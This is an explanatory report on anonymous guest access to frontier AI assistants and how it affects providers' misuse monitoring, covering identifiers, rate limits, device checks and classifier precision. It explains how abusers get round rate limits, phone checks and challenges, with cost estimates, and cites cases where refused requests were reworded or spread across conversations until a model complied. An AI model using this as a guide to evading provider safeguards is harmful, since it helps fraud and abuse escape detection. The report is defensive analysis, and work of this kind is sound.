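# Using frontier AI assistants without an account: what it does to misuse monitoring

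## What guest access is and what the provider can see

A frontier assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent built on one of the most capable AI models available. The best known are ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic), Copilot (Microsoft), Grok (xAI) and Meta AI. All of them offer accounts, and several also offer guest access, which lets people use the assistant on its website without creating an account or logging in.

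The provider is the company that runs the model and answers the requests. Providers also do misuse monitoring, which means they try to find harmful use of their assistants (fraud, malware, sexual images of real people), decide what it is and act on it. A provider normally keeps what it knows about a user, such as past conversations, a phone number or a payment card, in the user's account. Without an account, the provider has less information, though still a good deal.

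### No account, no name, no linking, no logging

Both critics and defenders of guest access tend to run four separate things together.

*No account* means that the user did not log in, and nothing more.

*No name* means that the provider does not know who the person is. Many account holders are nameless in this sense. For example, people can open the account they need to log in to Meta AI with an email address and a username, without giving a first or last name. Conversely, a guest who pastes in a CV for editing gives the provider a name without logging in.

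*No linking* means the provider cannot tell that two conversations came from the same user, whether or not it knows who that user is. Linking depends on identifiers, which are anything that lets a provider recognise a returning user, such as a cookie, a network address, an account or a passport number. A guest usually has a cookie and a network address.

Guest access is different from *no logging*, which means that the provider keeps no record of the conversation. When people use Grok without logging in, xAI (2025) says it may "collect and retain your content on an anonymous basis". As a result, guests in some regions outside the EU and UK cannot opt out of having their chats train xAI's models, though account holders can. Removing names from a log still leaves a record of the conversations. Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* describes an order for OpenAI to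 hand over that many "de-identified" conversations in a copyright case.

### How guest access arrived

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to guests on 1 April 2024, when more than 100 million people were already using it every week. In *Start using ChatGPT instantly* (2024), the company said it wanted to reach people who were curious about AI but had not bothered to set up an account. It also said it would block prompts and answers in a wider range of categories for guests. It did not list the categories, and the software developer Simon Willison remarked at the time on the lack of detail. OpenAI did not explain the extra blocking either, but the natural reading is that it knew less about these users and so decided to refuse more.

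Google followed with Gemini in March 2025. Anyone who opened the Gemini website in a private browsing window went straight to the chat, as Li reported in *Gemini app now available without Google Account sign in*. Guests could use only Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models, file uploads, chat history and the Android app all required a login. The site tries to sign in anyone whose browser already holds a Google login, as Snyder pointed out in *You can finally use Gemini without a Google account*. Many people therefore have to take an extra step, such as opening a private window, to use Gemini as a guest.

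Microsoft has gone in the opposite direction. At one stage it let people make up to ten requests to Copilot in Windows before signing in, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot is now rolling out*. In August 2026 it began requiring all Copilot users to log in, as Microsoft product manager Krishna Madhavan confirmed to Search Engine Roundtable in *Microsoft Forcing Copilot Users To Login But Not For Copilot Search Answers* (2026). The AI-written answers in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, stayed open to everyone. In its notes on that month's redesign of the Copilot app, Microsoft described a simpler and more cohesive product and did not mention misuse. A login rule can have purely commercial motives, so it isn't necessarily a safety measure.

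### What guests get now

The table follows the providers' own descriptions where they exist. These are OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* for ChatGPT, Google's *Use Gemini Apps* for Gemini, and Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* for Claude.

| Assistant | Open to guests? | Model | Files and images | History | Places and devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | One conversation at a time, current session only | Not in Europe, except the UK |
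| Gemini | Yes, on the web | No choice of model | No uploads, no image generation | None | Varies by location and device; the Android app needs a login |
| Copilot | No, since August 2026 | – | – | – | Copilot answers in Bing search need no login |
| Grok | Yes, as of May 2025 | Grok 3, as of August 2025 | Not specified | None after the session | Training opt-out varies by region |
| Meta AI | Accounts conflict | Not specified | Not specified | Login needed to save it | Not available everywhere |
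| Claude | No | – | – | – | Phone number from a supported location |

A ChatGPT guest who starts a new chat loses the old one. If the guest then signs up, the latest conversation moves into the new account, so a chat that began without an identity can later be linked to one. OpenAI also tracks the guest service separately. On 13 May 2026, it logged an outage of about 25 minutes as *Issues accessing ChatGPT for logged-out users* (2026). Presumably it could also tighten or switch off guest access separately.

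Guest access to ChatGPT is best compared with a free account, since guests can open one without paying. In August 2026 free accounts ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, then OpenAI's smallest model, with unlimited text chat. They also included image generation, file uploads, voice and some use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI doesn't promise guests any of these extras.

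Google sets roughly the same limits and states them publicly. Signed-out Gemini users can generally ask questions and get simple text back, but nearly everything that takes in a file, makes a picture or connects to another service needs a login. These limits prevent some kinds of misuse by guests altogether, such as uploading a photograph of a classmate and asking Gemini to alter it. They don't prevent misuse that needs only text, such as writing a phishing email.

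The table's entries for Meta AI and Grok are uncertain. On its help page, Meta describes logging in to the Meta AI website as optional, a way to save history and post videos. But when Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, Willison noted in *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* (2026) that trying it on the same site required a Facebook or Instagram login. Meta may have changed the rule in between, or it may apply different rules in different regions. Opening the site in a private window would show whether it currently requires a login. The description of Grok's guest use dates from May 2025. xAI's more recent *FAQ*, updated in July 2026, covers sign-in methods and account suspension but doesn't mention guests.

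Claude has the strictest requirements of the six. A new user must receive a six-digit code by text message, Anthropic rejects landlines and internet phone numbers, and one number can verify at most three accounts. Anthropic says this is to prevent spam and abuse. A phone number does not prove a user's legal name, though. That takes a government ID check, which is a much heavier demand.

### From the browser to the log

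Suppose someone opens chatgpt.com in a fresh browser window and asks a question without logging in. ChatGPT is the best example here because OpenAI publishes the name and lifetime of nearly every cookie it sets.

Cookies are small text files that a site leaves in the browser and reads again on later visits. OpenAI's *Cookie policy* classes some as necessary, and users cannot switch these off in its settings. One of them, "oai-did", lasts two years. OpenAI gives its purpose only as "service functionality", but the name looks like short for "device ID", so it may let OpenAI recognise a returning browser. Another cookie, for security, lasts a year. Cloudflare, a company that screens web traffic for many sites, adds several more security cookies, which last from half an hour to a year. Two others last for the session, and their names suggest that they record the city and country of the visitor's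 network address.

Each request a guest sends gives OpenAI the guest's network (IP) address, browser type and settings, and the date and time, which its *US privacy policy* (2026) calls "log data". The policy also lists the time zone, the type of computer or phone, the operating system and, depending on the device, its name and identifiers. OpenAI uses the network address to work out a general location, partly for security. None of this depends on an account. In the European version of the policy, which also covers guests in the UK, OpenAI mentions using cookies to keep preferences across sessions for people who are not logged in.

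The provider can also see the text of the chat, which is by far the most informative item for monitoring. OpenAI says it may monitor any content on its services to prevent misuse, and it makes no exception for guests. It also trains its models on guest chats by default. A guest can opt out, but the choice lasts only until they clear their cookies or switch to another browser or device.

As the opt-out shows, the cookie is a fragile identifier. It is precise, but a user can delete it in seconds. A network address is harder to do without, because the provider needs somewhere to send the reply, but a whole household or office may share one, and a phone gets a new one when it leaves the Wi-Fi. Device details and timing help link the two identifiers. If the cookie changes while the address, browser settings and subject of conversation stay the same, an analyst can reasonably suspect that the user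 is the same person, but can't be sure, because two flatmates with the same model of phone would look much alike.

Depending on the region and the user's privacy choices, chatgpt.com can also use advertising cookies from Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and Meta, some of which last more than a year. These companies often know their users' names. OpenAI says the cookies are for marketing measurement, and nothing in its policies suggests that it uses them to identify guests.

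OpenAI does not specify how long it keeps records of guest conversations. It keeps personal data for as long as it needs to provide the service or for purposes such as safety and security, and it may keep content that broke its rules. A guest's conversation disappears from the screen when the session ends, but that does not mean OpenAI has deleted it. xAI says it does not retain guests' data "for their use" after the session, which leaves open what it retains for its own use.

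When someone uses Gemini signed out, Google processes data such as the network address and browser type under its general privacy policy and does not associate this data with a Google Account. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which contains Google's promises about deletion, does not apply to signed-out use. Under that notice, Google keeps saved chats for 18 months by default and temporary chats for 72 hours, but temporary chat is available only to people who sign in. People who mainly worry about how long Google keeps their text may therefore do better with an account than without one.

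### What an account adds

When a person opens an account with OpenAI, the company collects a name, contact information, login credentials and a date of birth, as well as payment details and transaction history for paying users. For monitoring, the most valuable addition is probably the account itself, because it links conversations over months and across devices, even if the user clears their cookies. The provider can then check whether a user who makes a strange request has made similar ones before.

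Contact details let the provider warn a user, and requiring a phone number makes duplicate accounts more trouble to create. A payment card is better evidence of who the user is, because a bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity.

However, much of this takes time or money to build up. The name on a free account is whatever the user typed. A person who signed up five minutes ago with a throwaway email address has no history and no card, and looks to the provider very much like a guest with a fresh cookie. The difference is large only when an account is old, is paid for, or has passed a further check. People debating whether to require a login often overlook this.

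### Privacy relays

Some people reach a provider's model through a relay, a third-party service that passes its users' requests to the provider. Some relays operate without permission, which causes separate problems. Others have contracts with the providers. The clearest example is Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo. It needs no account, according to TechRadar's *Duck.ai by DuckDuckGo review*.

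The user's prompt goes first to DuckDuckGo's servers, which remove the network address and any other metadata containing personal information, then send the text to the model provider. DuckDuckGo explains that the request looks to OpenAI or Anthropic as if it came from DuckDuckGo. The providers have agreed to delete prompts and replies as soon as they have generated an answer, and not to train on them. If a user turns on approximate location to get local results, DuckDuckGo guesses the nearest city and passes on only that.

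The provider still receives the text of each prompt, because the model needs it to answer, and that text can reveal who the user is. In the *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service*, DuckDuckGo points out that nobody can tell whether personal details in a prompt belong to the person who typed it. Such details are not proof, but a prompt that contains a full CV and asks for help with "my" cover letter is quite a strong hint that the CV is the user's own.

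Apple announced a similar arrangement for iPhones in June 2024. People would be able to use ChatGPT through Siri without an account, Apple would obscure their IP addresses, and OpenAI would not store their requests. If they connected a ChatGPT account, OpenAI's ordinary data policies would apply.

Permitted relays come closest to real anonymity of the ways of using these models described so far. Users need no account and give no name, the provider does not link their requests, and, if everyone keeps to the contract, it keeps no log. Permitted relays also show that a provider may not apply its website's rules everywhere its models are used. Anthropic requires a phone number to chat on Claude's own site, yet it supplies models to Duck.ai, whose users give none. In exchange, Anthropic gets a known business partner, DuckDuckGo. If one Duck.ai user sends a flood of harmful requests, Anthropic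 can refuse each of them or complain to DuckDuckGo, but only DuckDuckGo could single that user out.

### Limiting, detecting and tracing

Misuse monitoring involves three jobs, and they need different amounts of information about the user.

Limiting means capping how much anyone can do. A rate limit sets a maximum number of requests for one identifier in a given time, such as the ten Copilot requests Microsoft allowed before sign-in, so that one person or script can't send thousands. To enforce it, the provider needs an identifier that lasts long enough to count requests against and is hard to replace; knowing the user's name doesn't help. Guest identifiers tend to be easy to replace.

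A provider can detect much of the misuse from the text of a conversation alone. xAI describes using automated classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) and a small number of staff who may read conversations when investigating potential misuse. If a guest asks outright for working ransomware, a classifier can flag the request without information about who sent it. But the provider has to link conversations to detect harm that is spread across messages that are each innocent on their own, such as a dozen questions over a fortnight that add up to a plan for defrauding a particular pensioner.

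Tracing comes after detection and requires the most information. The provider may want to find the same user's other conversations, keep that user from coming back or, in serious cases, identify the person or organisation responsible (attribution). xAI warns account holders that repeated attempts to generate prohibited content can lead to suspension, and that it reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, which may lead to prosecution. A guest has no account to suspend, but the provider can still report what it has, usually a network address and a time. Investigators would then have to ask the internet company who was using that address.

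### Why people want guest access, and why others want logins

The oldest argument for guest access is that it reaches more people. Willison thought OpenAI's 2024 decision to offer it made sense because having to create an account had kept a huge number of people from ever trying a chatbot. Another argument is privacy. Snyder presented the main appeal of signed-out Gemini as getting help from the chatbot without tying the data to yourself. In a Microsoft forum post, *Copilot on Edge Android InPrivate Now Requires Sign‑In*, one user complained about losing guest access mainly because it had been an easy way to keep conversations separate.

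Some people may use guest access to ask a sensitive question, about a symptom, a debt, a sexual worry or a violent partner, without leaving it in a saved history that someone else in the house could open. The danger for them is a relative with the password, and guest access protects against that rather well, whatever the provider keeps in its own logs.

People who favour logins argue that they preserve history, deter misuse and make users accountable. Saved chats are useful to the provider's investigators as well as to users, who can return to them. The argument for deterrence is that people behave better when they have something to lose, and the argument for accountability is that someone can answer for the harm afterwards. All three came up in January 2026, when Grok users were producing sexualised pictures of women and children. xAI restricted image creation and editing to paying subscribers,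 who leave a payment trail. DW reported that the purpose was to prevent anonymous users from abusing the tool.

Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the restriction covered Grok on the social network X, but the separate Grok app still made images without a subscription. xAI also blocked the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This block did not depend on the user's identity and applied to everyone, including paying subscribers.

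## Limiting use when there are no accounts

A rate limit can't stop someone who wants one harmful answer, because even the strictest limit lets the first question through. The model and classifiers that read the text have to catch that question. Rate limits matter for misuse that takes many requests, such as a fraudster generating a different scam message for each of ten thousand targets, or a business running its whole product on a free allowance.

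### The token bucket

Many services enforce their limits with a rule known as the token bucket. Each user has an imaginary bucket that holds at most *B* tokens and gains *r* new ones an hour until it is full. Every message costs one token, and a user with an empty bucket has to wait. (AI companies also use "token" for the fragments of text that models read and write, and usually charge by the number of them. The tokens in the bucket are just permits.)

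If the bucket starts full, the number of messages a user can send in *t* hours is at most

*B* + *rt*

because the user starts with *B* tokens, receives no more than *rt* new ones and can't spend any of them twice. Take a bucket that holds 10 tokens and gains 10 an hour. A guest can send ten messages in a burst and then one every six minutes, which makes at most 20 in the first hour and 40 in the first three. People tend to use chatbots in bursts with long gaps between them, so this suits them better than a fixed wait after each message.

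A service can delay traffic over its limit or let it through at a lower priority instead of refusing it, according to the networking textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*. An assistant might do something like the latter by sending extra messages to a smaller model.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket for the company's API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Anthropic sets the limits for each customer organisation and, partly to prevent fraud, may give new organisations lower limits until they have built up a history.

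That works because Anthropic knows which organisation is sending each request. A provider with guests needs a separate bucket for each one. A shared bucket would protect the provider's budget, but a single script could empty it and lock everyone else out. To keep separate buckets, the provider needs an identifier to tell guests apart. Anyone who obtains *N* identifiers gets *N* buckets, which raises the ceiling to *N*(*B* + *rt*). With 50 identifiers, the guest in the example could send 1,000 messages in the first hour instead of 20. How well a limit works therefore depends largely on how difficult or expensive it is to obtain many identifiers.

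### Cookies and network addresses

A cookie requires no effort from honest guests, but abusers can replace it with almost none. When they do this on a large scale, the provider sees a surge of apparent newcomers who use up their whole allowance, never come back and share surprisingly few network addresses. Honest guests can produce part of this pattern too. People often use Gemini as guests in a private window, which discards its cookies when they close it, so a regular guest may look like a new one every day.

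Network addresses are harder to replace, but sharing goes far beyond a household or an office. IPv4, the older kind of address, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, so internet companies often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single one, and most of those customers don't know it. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, trained a program to recognise shared addresses and examined how websites that use Cloudflare treated them. Automated traffic made up 4.8% of traffic from the typical shared address and 4.7% from the typical unshared one, and the average was lower for shared addresses (7% against 13.1%). Yet the websites applied rate limits to shared addresses three times as often. Sharing is heaviest in Africa and parts of Asia, where internet use grew after organisations in North America and Europe had received the largest blocks of addresses.

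An assistant would run into the same problem as those ordinary websites. Suppose a provider allows each address 100 messages a day, 2,000 people share one address, and 5% of them use the assistant on a given day. Those 100 people would get one message each. A cap of 2,000 would give them 20 each, but would also let an abuser with an unshared address send 2,000. To avoid both problems, the provider has to set a higher cap for addresses it believes many people share.

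The newer IPv6 addresses cause the opposite problem. They are so plentiful that one household normally gets an enormous block of them, so the provider has to count the whole block as one user.

Abusers can also rent access to other people's addresses through residential proxies, services that route traffic through home internet connections. *Free tokens for sale*, from the login and identity software company Okta, points out that these connections often have little or no history of abuse, which makes them risky to block. If abusers are evading an address limit with proxies, the provider may notice the same device details or scripted behavior at many addresses. If the limit is too strict, refusals will be concentrated at addresses shared by many different browsers.

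### Device fingerprints

A device fingerprint combines details such as the browser version, screen size, fonts and graphics hardware, which together may be unusual enough to single out one device. Fingerprinting requires no effort from honest guests, but it is more intrusive than a cookie because they can't clear it. It also mixes up people with identical equipment.

Abusers can fake these details with widely available software. Stripe, a payments company that sells fraud detection, still counts a fingerprint that recurs across many accounts among the strongest signs of abuse. Its *How to detect fake users and multiaccount sign-up abuse* explains that faking fingerprints consistently for many accounts takes effort, which abusers sometimes skip. Impossible combinations, such as a supposed iPhone with a desktop computer's graphics card, can also reveal careless fakes.

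### Challenges, puzzles and proof of a real device

A human-verification challenge gives visitors a task meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus. Some versions only run checks in the background of the browser. Honest guests usually lose a few seconds, but those with poor eyesight or strict privacy settings may lose much more time. Abusers can pay for people or software to pass the challenges in bulk, and AI that reads images has made picture puzzles much less effective. When a challenge is failing, the pass rate looks normal, but the guests who pass behave like scripts, sending messages at regular intervals all night.

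Proof of work makes the guest's device solve a computational puzzle before it can send a message. It needs no identifier because it limits use by requiring computation for each message, instead of counting messages. Honest guests have to wait longer and use more battery, especially those with old phones.

It is hard to choose the right difficulty for the puzzles. Suppose a puzzle takes one processor core ten seconds, and an abuser can rent cores for 5 cents an hour. Each puzzle then costs the abuser about $0.00014, or $14 for 100,000. A puzzle hard enough to deter that abuser would keep everyone else waiting for minutes. The provider can watch for solutions that arrive faster than any phone or laptop could find them, and for honest visitors who give up.

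With device attestation, a device sends the provider a cryptographically signed statement that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its software. People with recent phones notice nothing, but people with old, modified or unusual devices may be unable to use the assistant. The provider also depends on the companies that issue the statements, such as Apple and Google. An abuser may have to buy another phone to pass as a second user, so attestation could be the most expensive of these checks to defeat. One sign that it is failing might be hundreds of phones of the same cheap model in use around the clock. A statement may also prove that a device is genuine without revealing which device it is, in which case the provider still needs a way to count each device's messages, perhaps with a cryptographic token that doesn't identify the user.

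Okta, which sells passkey support, similarly argues that AI providers should require a passkey at sign-up. A passkey is a cryptographic key that a device creates for one website and that the user typically unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. Okta reports that it has not yet seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks, but that may be only because few services require them. It also claims that abusers can't create passkeys in bulk, which is true only if the service checks that each one comes from separate hardware.

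Each of these checks can fail, so Stripe recommends combining them. Its method links accounts that share a fingerprint, address or phone number, then scores each account by the number and strength of its links. Most people see no extra check, doubtful cases get a quick one, and the most suspicious accounts have to wait before they can use whatever abusers want. An assistant could treat guests the same way and ask for a login only when a guest looks suspicious, so most guests wouldn't need an account.

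### The price of 100,000 messages a day

Suppose an operator wants to send 100,000 messages a day through an assistant that allows each guest 20 a day. The operator needs 5,000 identifiers. The prices that follow are assumptions. A fresh cookie might cost about $0.001, for a total of $5. An account with a verified phone number might cost about $0.20, for a total of $1,000, and an account that has passed some further check might cost about $5, for a total of $25,000.

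The evidence for the middle price comes from other platforms, mostly social networks and shops. Researchers at the University of Cambridge spent a year tracking the market for text-message verifications, in which sellers use large stocks of SIM cards to receive the codes that websites send to new users. The Jerusalem Post reported that a throwaway number typically cost less than 30 US cents, which one of the researchers, Jon Roozenbeek, called "absolutely trivial". Average prices ranged from 8 cents for Facebook to 12 cents for Amazon, according to Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*. Because the sellers use SIM cards, a service that rejects internet phone numbers, as Anthropic does, won't necessarily block their numbers. Verifications were much more expensive in Japan and Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID.

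So a phone check can make an identifier a hundred or more times as expensive as a cookie. But the sums above assume that every identifier lasts only one day. If it lasts longer, the operator's average daily cost is

(messages a day ÷ daily allowance) × price of an identifier ÷ days it lasts

| Price of one identifier | Daily cost if it lasts one day | Daily cost if it lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|
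| $0.001 | $5 | $0.17 |
| $0.20 | $1,000 | $33 |
| $5 | $25,000 | $833 |

A login requirement does little to limit bulk use if abusive accounts stay open for months. An account that costs $0.20 and lasts 200 days works out to $0.001 per day, the same as a $0.001 guest identifier that the operator has to replace daily. Accounts also often come with a larger allowance, so an operator needs fewer of them.

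Whether abuse is profitable can depend on how long accounts last. Suppose a provider charges one cent a message, and a reseller sells 100,000 messages a day at an 80% discount, taking in $200. The reseller would lose $800 a day if it had to buy 5,000 new accounts every day at $0.20 each, but would make about $167 a day if the accounts lasted a month.

Providers can improve these odds by closing abusive accounts quickly or by setting low usage limits for new accounts, as Anthropic does for new API customers. An abuser may respond by opening accounts and letting them age, which Okta lists among the reasons people create fake accounts.

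### Free chatbots as a supply for other software

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 513 projects that turn free AI services into APIs for other software. Using an AI coding agent and manual checks, the study traced 1,588 paths by which these projects could pass a request to one of 64 AI services and return the answer. Most of the projects (93.0%) date from 2026.

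The number of projects is a poor guide to how much people use them. The median project had one star, GitHub's version of a bookmark. Ninety projects shared parts of their development history with others. Of the 199 projects that the researchers could follow for three full months after the month they were created, 55% had no changes during those three months.

One of the more popular projects, Aurora, repackages ChatGPT's guest access as an API. Other software sends Aurora a request, and Aurora passes it to ChatGPT as if a guest had typed it, so nobody needs an OpenAI account. Its GitHub page dates from April 2024, the month OpenAI opened ChatGPT to guests. Hou and colleagues studied Aurora's public code and did not report anyone selling access through it.

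Most of the projects targeted services other than ChatGPT. Only 37 used ChatGPT's website, with or without an account, compared with 105 for the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and 86 for Gemini. In April 2026, the maintainer of one DeepSeek project complained that operators were registering DeepSeek accounts in bulk and using the project to relay other people's requests.

The researchers found code for choosing or rotating between accounts on 19.1% of the paths, which lets an operator with several accounts use all their allowances. They found code for dealing with access challenges on 195 paths, or about 12%. This is evidence from AI services that abusers plan for both logins and challenges, though code alone can't show how many accounts an operator has or how often the provider catches them.

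Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 explicitly banned at least one of the practices involved in this kind of use. Such a ban gives the provider grounds to close an account, but it doesn't make the next account more expensive.

### How many sign-ups are duplicates

Hou and colleagues cite a March 2026 analysis in which Stripe looked for multi-account abuse, where one person opens several accounts, for example to claim a free trial repeatedly. Stripe suspected it in 7.4% of sign-ups at AI companies. All of these people had registered, so a login requirement had not stopped them.

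A few months later, Stripe linked more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to multi-account abuse, well above the earlier 7.4% (Bakouch, *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*). Some of the increase may be real, since Stripe's software detected 6.2 times as many abusive free trials over the winter of 2025–26 (Lin and Wang, *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*). But Stripe may also have changed what it counts. On a product page, Stripe describes the one in six as registrations by "bad actors already known to Stripe", and someone with a record of fraud elsewhere isn't necessarily opening a second account. That makes the newer figure harder to interpret than the 7.4%.

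Both numbers come from a company that sells protection against the problem, and they cover AI companies that use Stripe, not frontier assistants in particular. They also aren't rates of dangerous use, since a student who takes a second free trial may cost a start-up money without harming anyone else.

Roberts (2026) reported in *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking havoc* that some start-ups have stopped offering free trials because people abuse them. At one company, the abuse had raised the cost of winning each new customer to $500. Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, told Roberts that abusers now use AI agents to use up a free allowance in minutes, before anyone can investigate. A cap on use in the first hour therefore does more to limit this abuse than a review the next day.

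Simple limits can still catch careless abusers. Okta found more than 105,000 probable bot attempts to sign up for an AI video service from only 251 addresses. That is over 400 attempts per address, enough to exceed even a generous per-address limit. Okta's blog post says the attempts took place over three years, but Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* says they fell within one month, so "three years" is probably a misprint.

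### The resale market

Unauthorised relays sell access to AI models, and Okta found them offering 70–90% off subscription prices. According to its website, a relay called Poison Claude collected cloud accounts that came with free credits and passed each customer's request through one of them. It charged 5–15% of the official price. A status page that its operators accidentally left public listed 881 users.

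A larger trade appears to serve customers in China. Resellers there get their supply from free trials, poorly protected customer-support chatbots and sometimes stolen credit cards, according to Willison's (2026) summary of an investigation by Matt Lenhard. Some buyers want a lower price, some live where the provider doesn't offer its service, and some want to collect a model's answers to train another model.

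Guest access probably supplies little of what these relays sell. Okta found them advertising Claude Opus models and OpenAI's Codex, which are worth much more than the basic chat that guests get. Claude isn't open to guests, and Poison Claude seems to have got its access through Amazon's cloud service, where new customers could get $100 in credits. Free credits on a partner's platform may expose a provider to more bulk resale than a small guest allowance on its own website.

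Relays also make accounts less useful for monitoring. An unauthorised relay sends many customers' requests through one account, so a provider that treats the account's history as one person's activity may draw the wrong conclusions. If the provider closes the account, the relay can move its customers to another. The provider also has no contracted partner to complain to, whereas with Duck.ai it does.

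A relay's customers also take risks. The operator can read every prompt and may sell them, or may secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one it advertised. Someone who wants privacy would usually be better off using the provider's own website without an account.

Abusers can also steal accounts. Gizmodo reported on sellers offering stolen logins for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with bulk discounts and money-back guarantees. Criminals had used malware to copy the session data that keeps a person logged in, so they needed neither the password nor the second security check. A stolen account can look more trustworthy to the provider than a new one because it has a history and perhaps a payment card.

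When an account is stolen, its rightful owner may have to deal with the bill. Okta describes one organisation that lost nearly $1 million and a software architect who received an unexpected bill for $25,000. Guests don't face this risk because they have no account to steal.

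## Detecting misuse without a user's history

A rate limit lets the first harmful request through, so the provider also has to look for misuse in what people write. It can do this in several layers, some of which need only a single message, while others compare conversations held weeks apart or by different people.

| Layer | What the provider examines | Needs linking? | Effect of guest access |
|---|---|---|---|
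| Refusal by the model | The conversation so far | No | None |
| Message classifier | One message or reply | No | None |
| Conversation review | One whole conversation | No | None, if the provider stores the conversation |
| One user's pattern | Several conversations by the same user | Yes | Works only while the identifier lasts |
| Patterns across users | Conversations by many users | Sometimes | Loses account data, keeps text and network data |

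### What a single conversation reveals

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. A refusal depends on the text of the conversation, so it should work as well for guests as for account holders. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations for *WILDCHAT* from two free chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models and required no account. In April and May 2023, the chatbots' replies were toxic (sexual, hateful, violent and so on) more often than the users' messages. After June the share of toxic replies fell sharply, though users still had no accounts. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to an update of OpenAI's models.

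Refusals often fail, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that the company shut down, describes an Iranian spyware developer. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread the work over separate conversations that each looked innocent. In another case, Claude refused to write a surveillance report for a user with links to a Chinese police academy, but after the user reworded the request, it gave advice that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". A provider that links conversations can notice when someone tries again after a refusal, but if a guest does so with a fresh cookie, the two conversations look unrelated.

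The next layer is a classifier that scores each message or reply and blocks or flags anything above a threshold the provider sets. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more honest messages. Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers on the same user messages. OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 6.05% of them and an open-source program called Detoxify flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. When the researchers checked messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic. Together the two flagged 10.46%, so if nearly all those flags were right, Moderation found at most about 58% of the toxic messages.

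Some misuse is hard for even a very good classifier to recognise. Anthropic designed its biology classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons. The classifier let two researchers work on venoms and toxins largely unimpeded, because the same work could lead to painkillers and other medicines. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such fields, and that safe access to advanced biology features will also require information about the user's account and institution. A provider can't get that information from a guest's cookie.

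A person or a second program can also review the whole conversation. Someone who asks for a translation of "I know where your daughter goes to school" may have received that threat or may be about to send it, and the earlier messages usually show which. This method, too, works as well for guests as for account holders, as long as the provider keeps the conversation long enough to review it.

Some frauds can't be detected even from a complete conversation. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio advertised its service as fully human and charged users for messages. Each exchange looked like ordinary role play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all of those Anthropic sampled. Investigators found the deception only when they looked at the business behind the conversations.

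### Why most flags are wrong

Serious misuse is rare, which makes it hard to detect even with a good classifier. Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are serious misuse, a base rate of one in 100,000. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest conversations. Each day it flags 90 cases of misuse and about 10,000 honest conversations, so only 0.9% of its flags are correct.

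The share of flags that are right is called precision. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of misuse that the classifier catches and *f* the share of honest conversations that it wrongly flags, then

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Catching all the misuse, instead of 90% of it, would raise the classifier's precision only from 0.9% to 1%. For half its flags to be right, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one honest conversation in 111,000, instead of one in 1,000. These rates are assumptions, since Anthropic's report gives no error rates for its classifiers. The two WildChat classifiers disagree with each other, which suggests that the 90% figure may be too high.

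The harm from low precision depends on what the provider does with a flag. If the software only blocks a reply, one honest conversation in a thousand gets an unnecessary refusal, which is annoying but probably acceptable. Banning 10,000 honest users a day, or reporting them to the police, would be intolerable. Human review is possible but expensive. Reviewing 10,090 flagged conversations a day at three minutes each would take about 505 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour days.

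A second check can help a lot without linking a user's conversations. Suppose a slower and more expensive model rereads only the flagged conversations, and keeps 90% of the real cases but only 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real cases and 100 false ones, a precision of 45%. The provider could do this as easily for guests as for account holders, and would run the expensive model on only about one conversation in a thousand. But the second model may make the same mistakes as the first, such as flagging a murder scene in a novel.

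### Counting flags for each user

Linking each user's conversations can also raise precision. Suppose the same 10 million conversations come from a million users with ten conversations each. Ten of these users misuse the assistant in every conversation, which gives the same 100 cases as before. The provider now acts only when a user has collected several flags in a day.

An honest user has a one in a billion chance of being flagged in any given three conversations (0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001). There are 120 ways to choose three conversations out of ten, so the chance of at least three flags is about 120 in a billion. Among a million honest users, this happens to about one person every eight days. A misuser can expect flags on nine of the ten conversations and is practically certain to get at least three.

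| Flags required in a day | Honest users flagged | Misusers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,955 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 10 | 99% |

The classifier is no better than before. The whole improvement comes from knowing which conversations belong together.

If the misusers are guests who get a fresh cookie for every conversation, the provider sees 100 users with one conversation each, and none of them can reach three flags. The provider can still count guests who keep the same cookie all day as easily as it counts account holders, but it loses track of people who have a reason to hide, along with honest guests who browse in private windows.

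Counting flags by network address instead creates false alarms. In the earlier example, 2,000 people share an address and 100 of them use the assistant on a given day. If each has ten conversations, the address produces 1,000 conversations and, on average, one false flag. Even with no misuse, about 8% of such addresses would reach three flags on a given day by chance.

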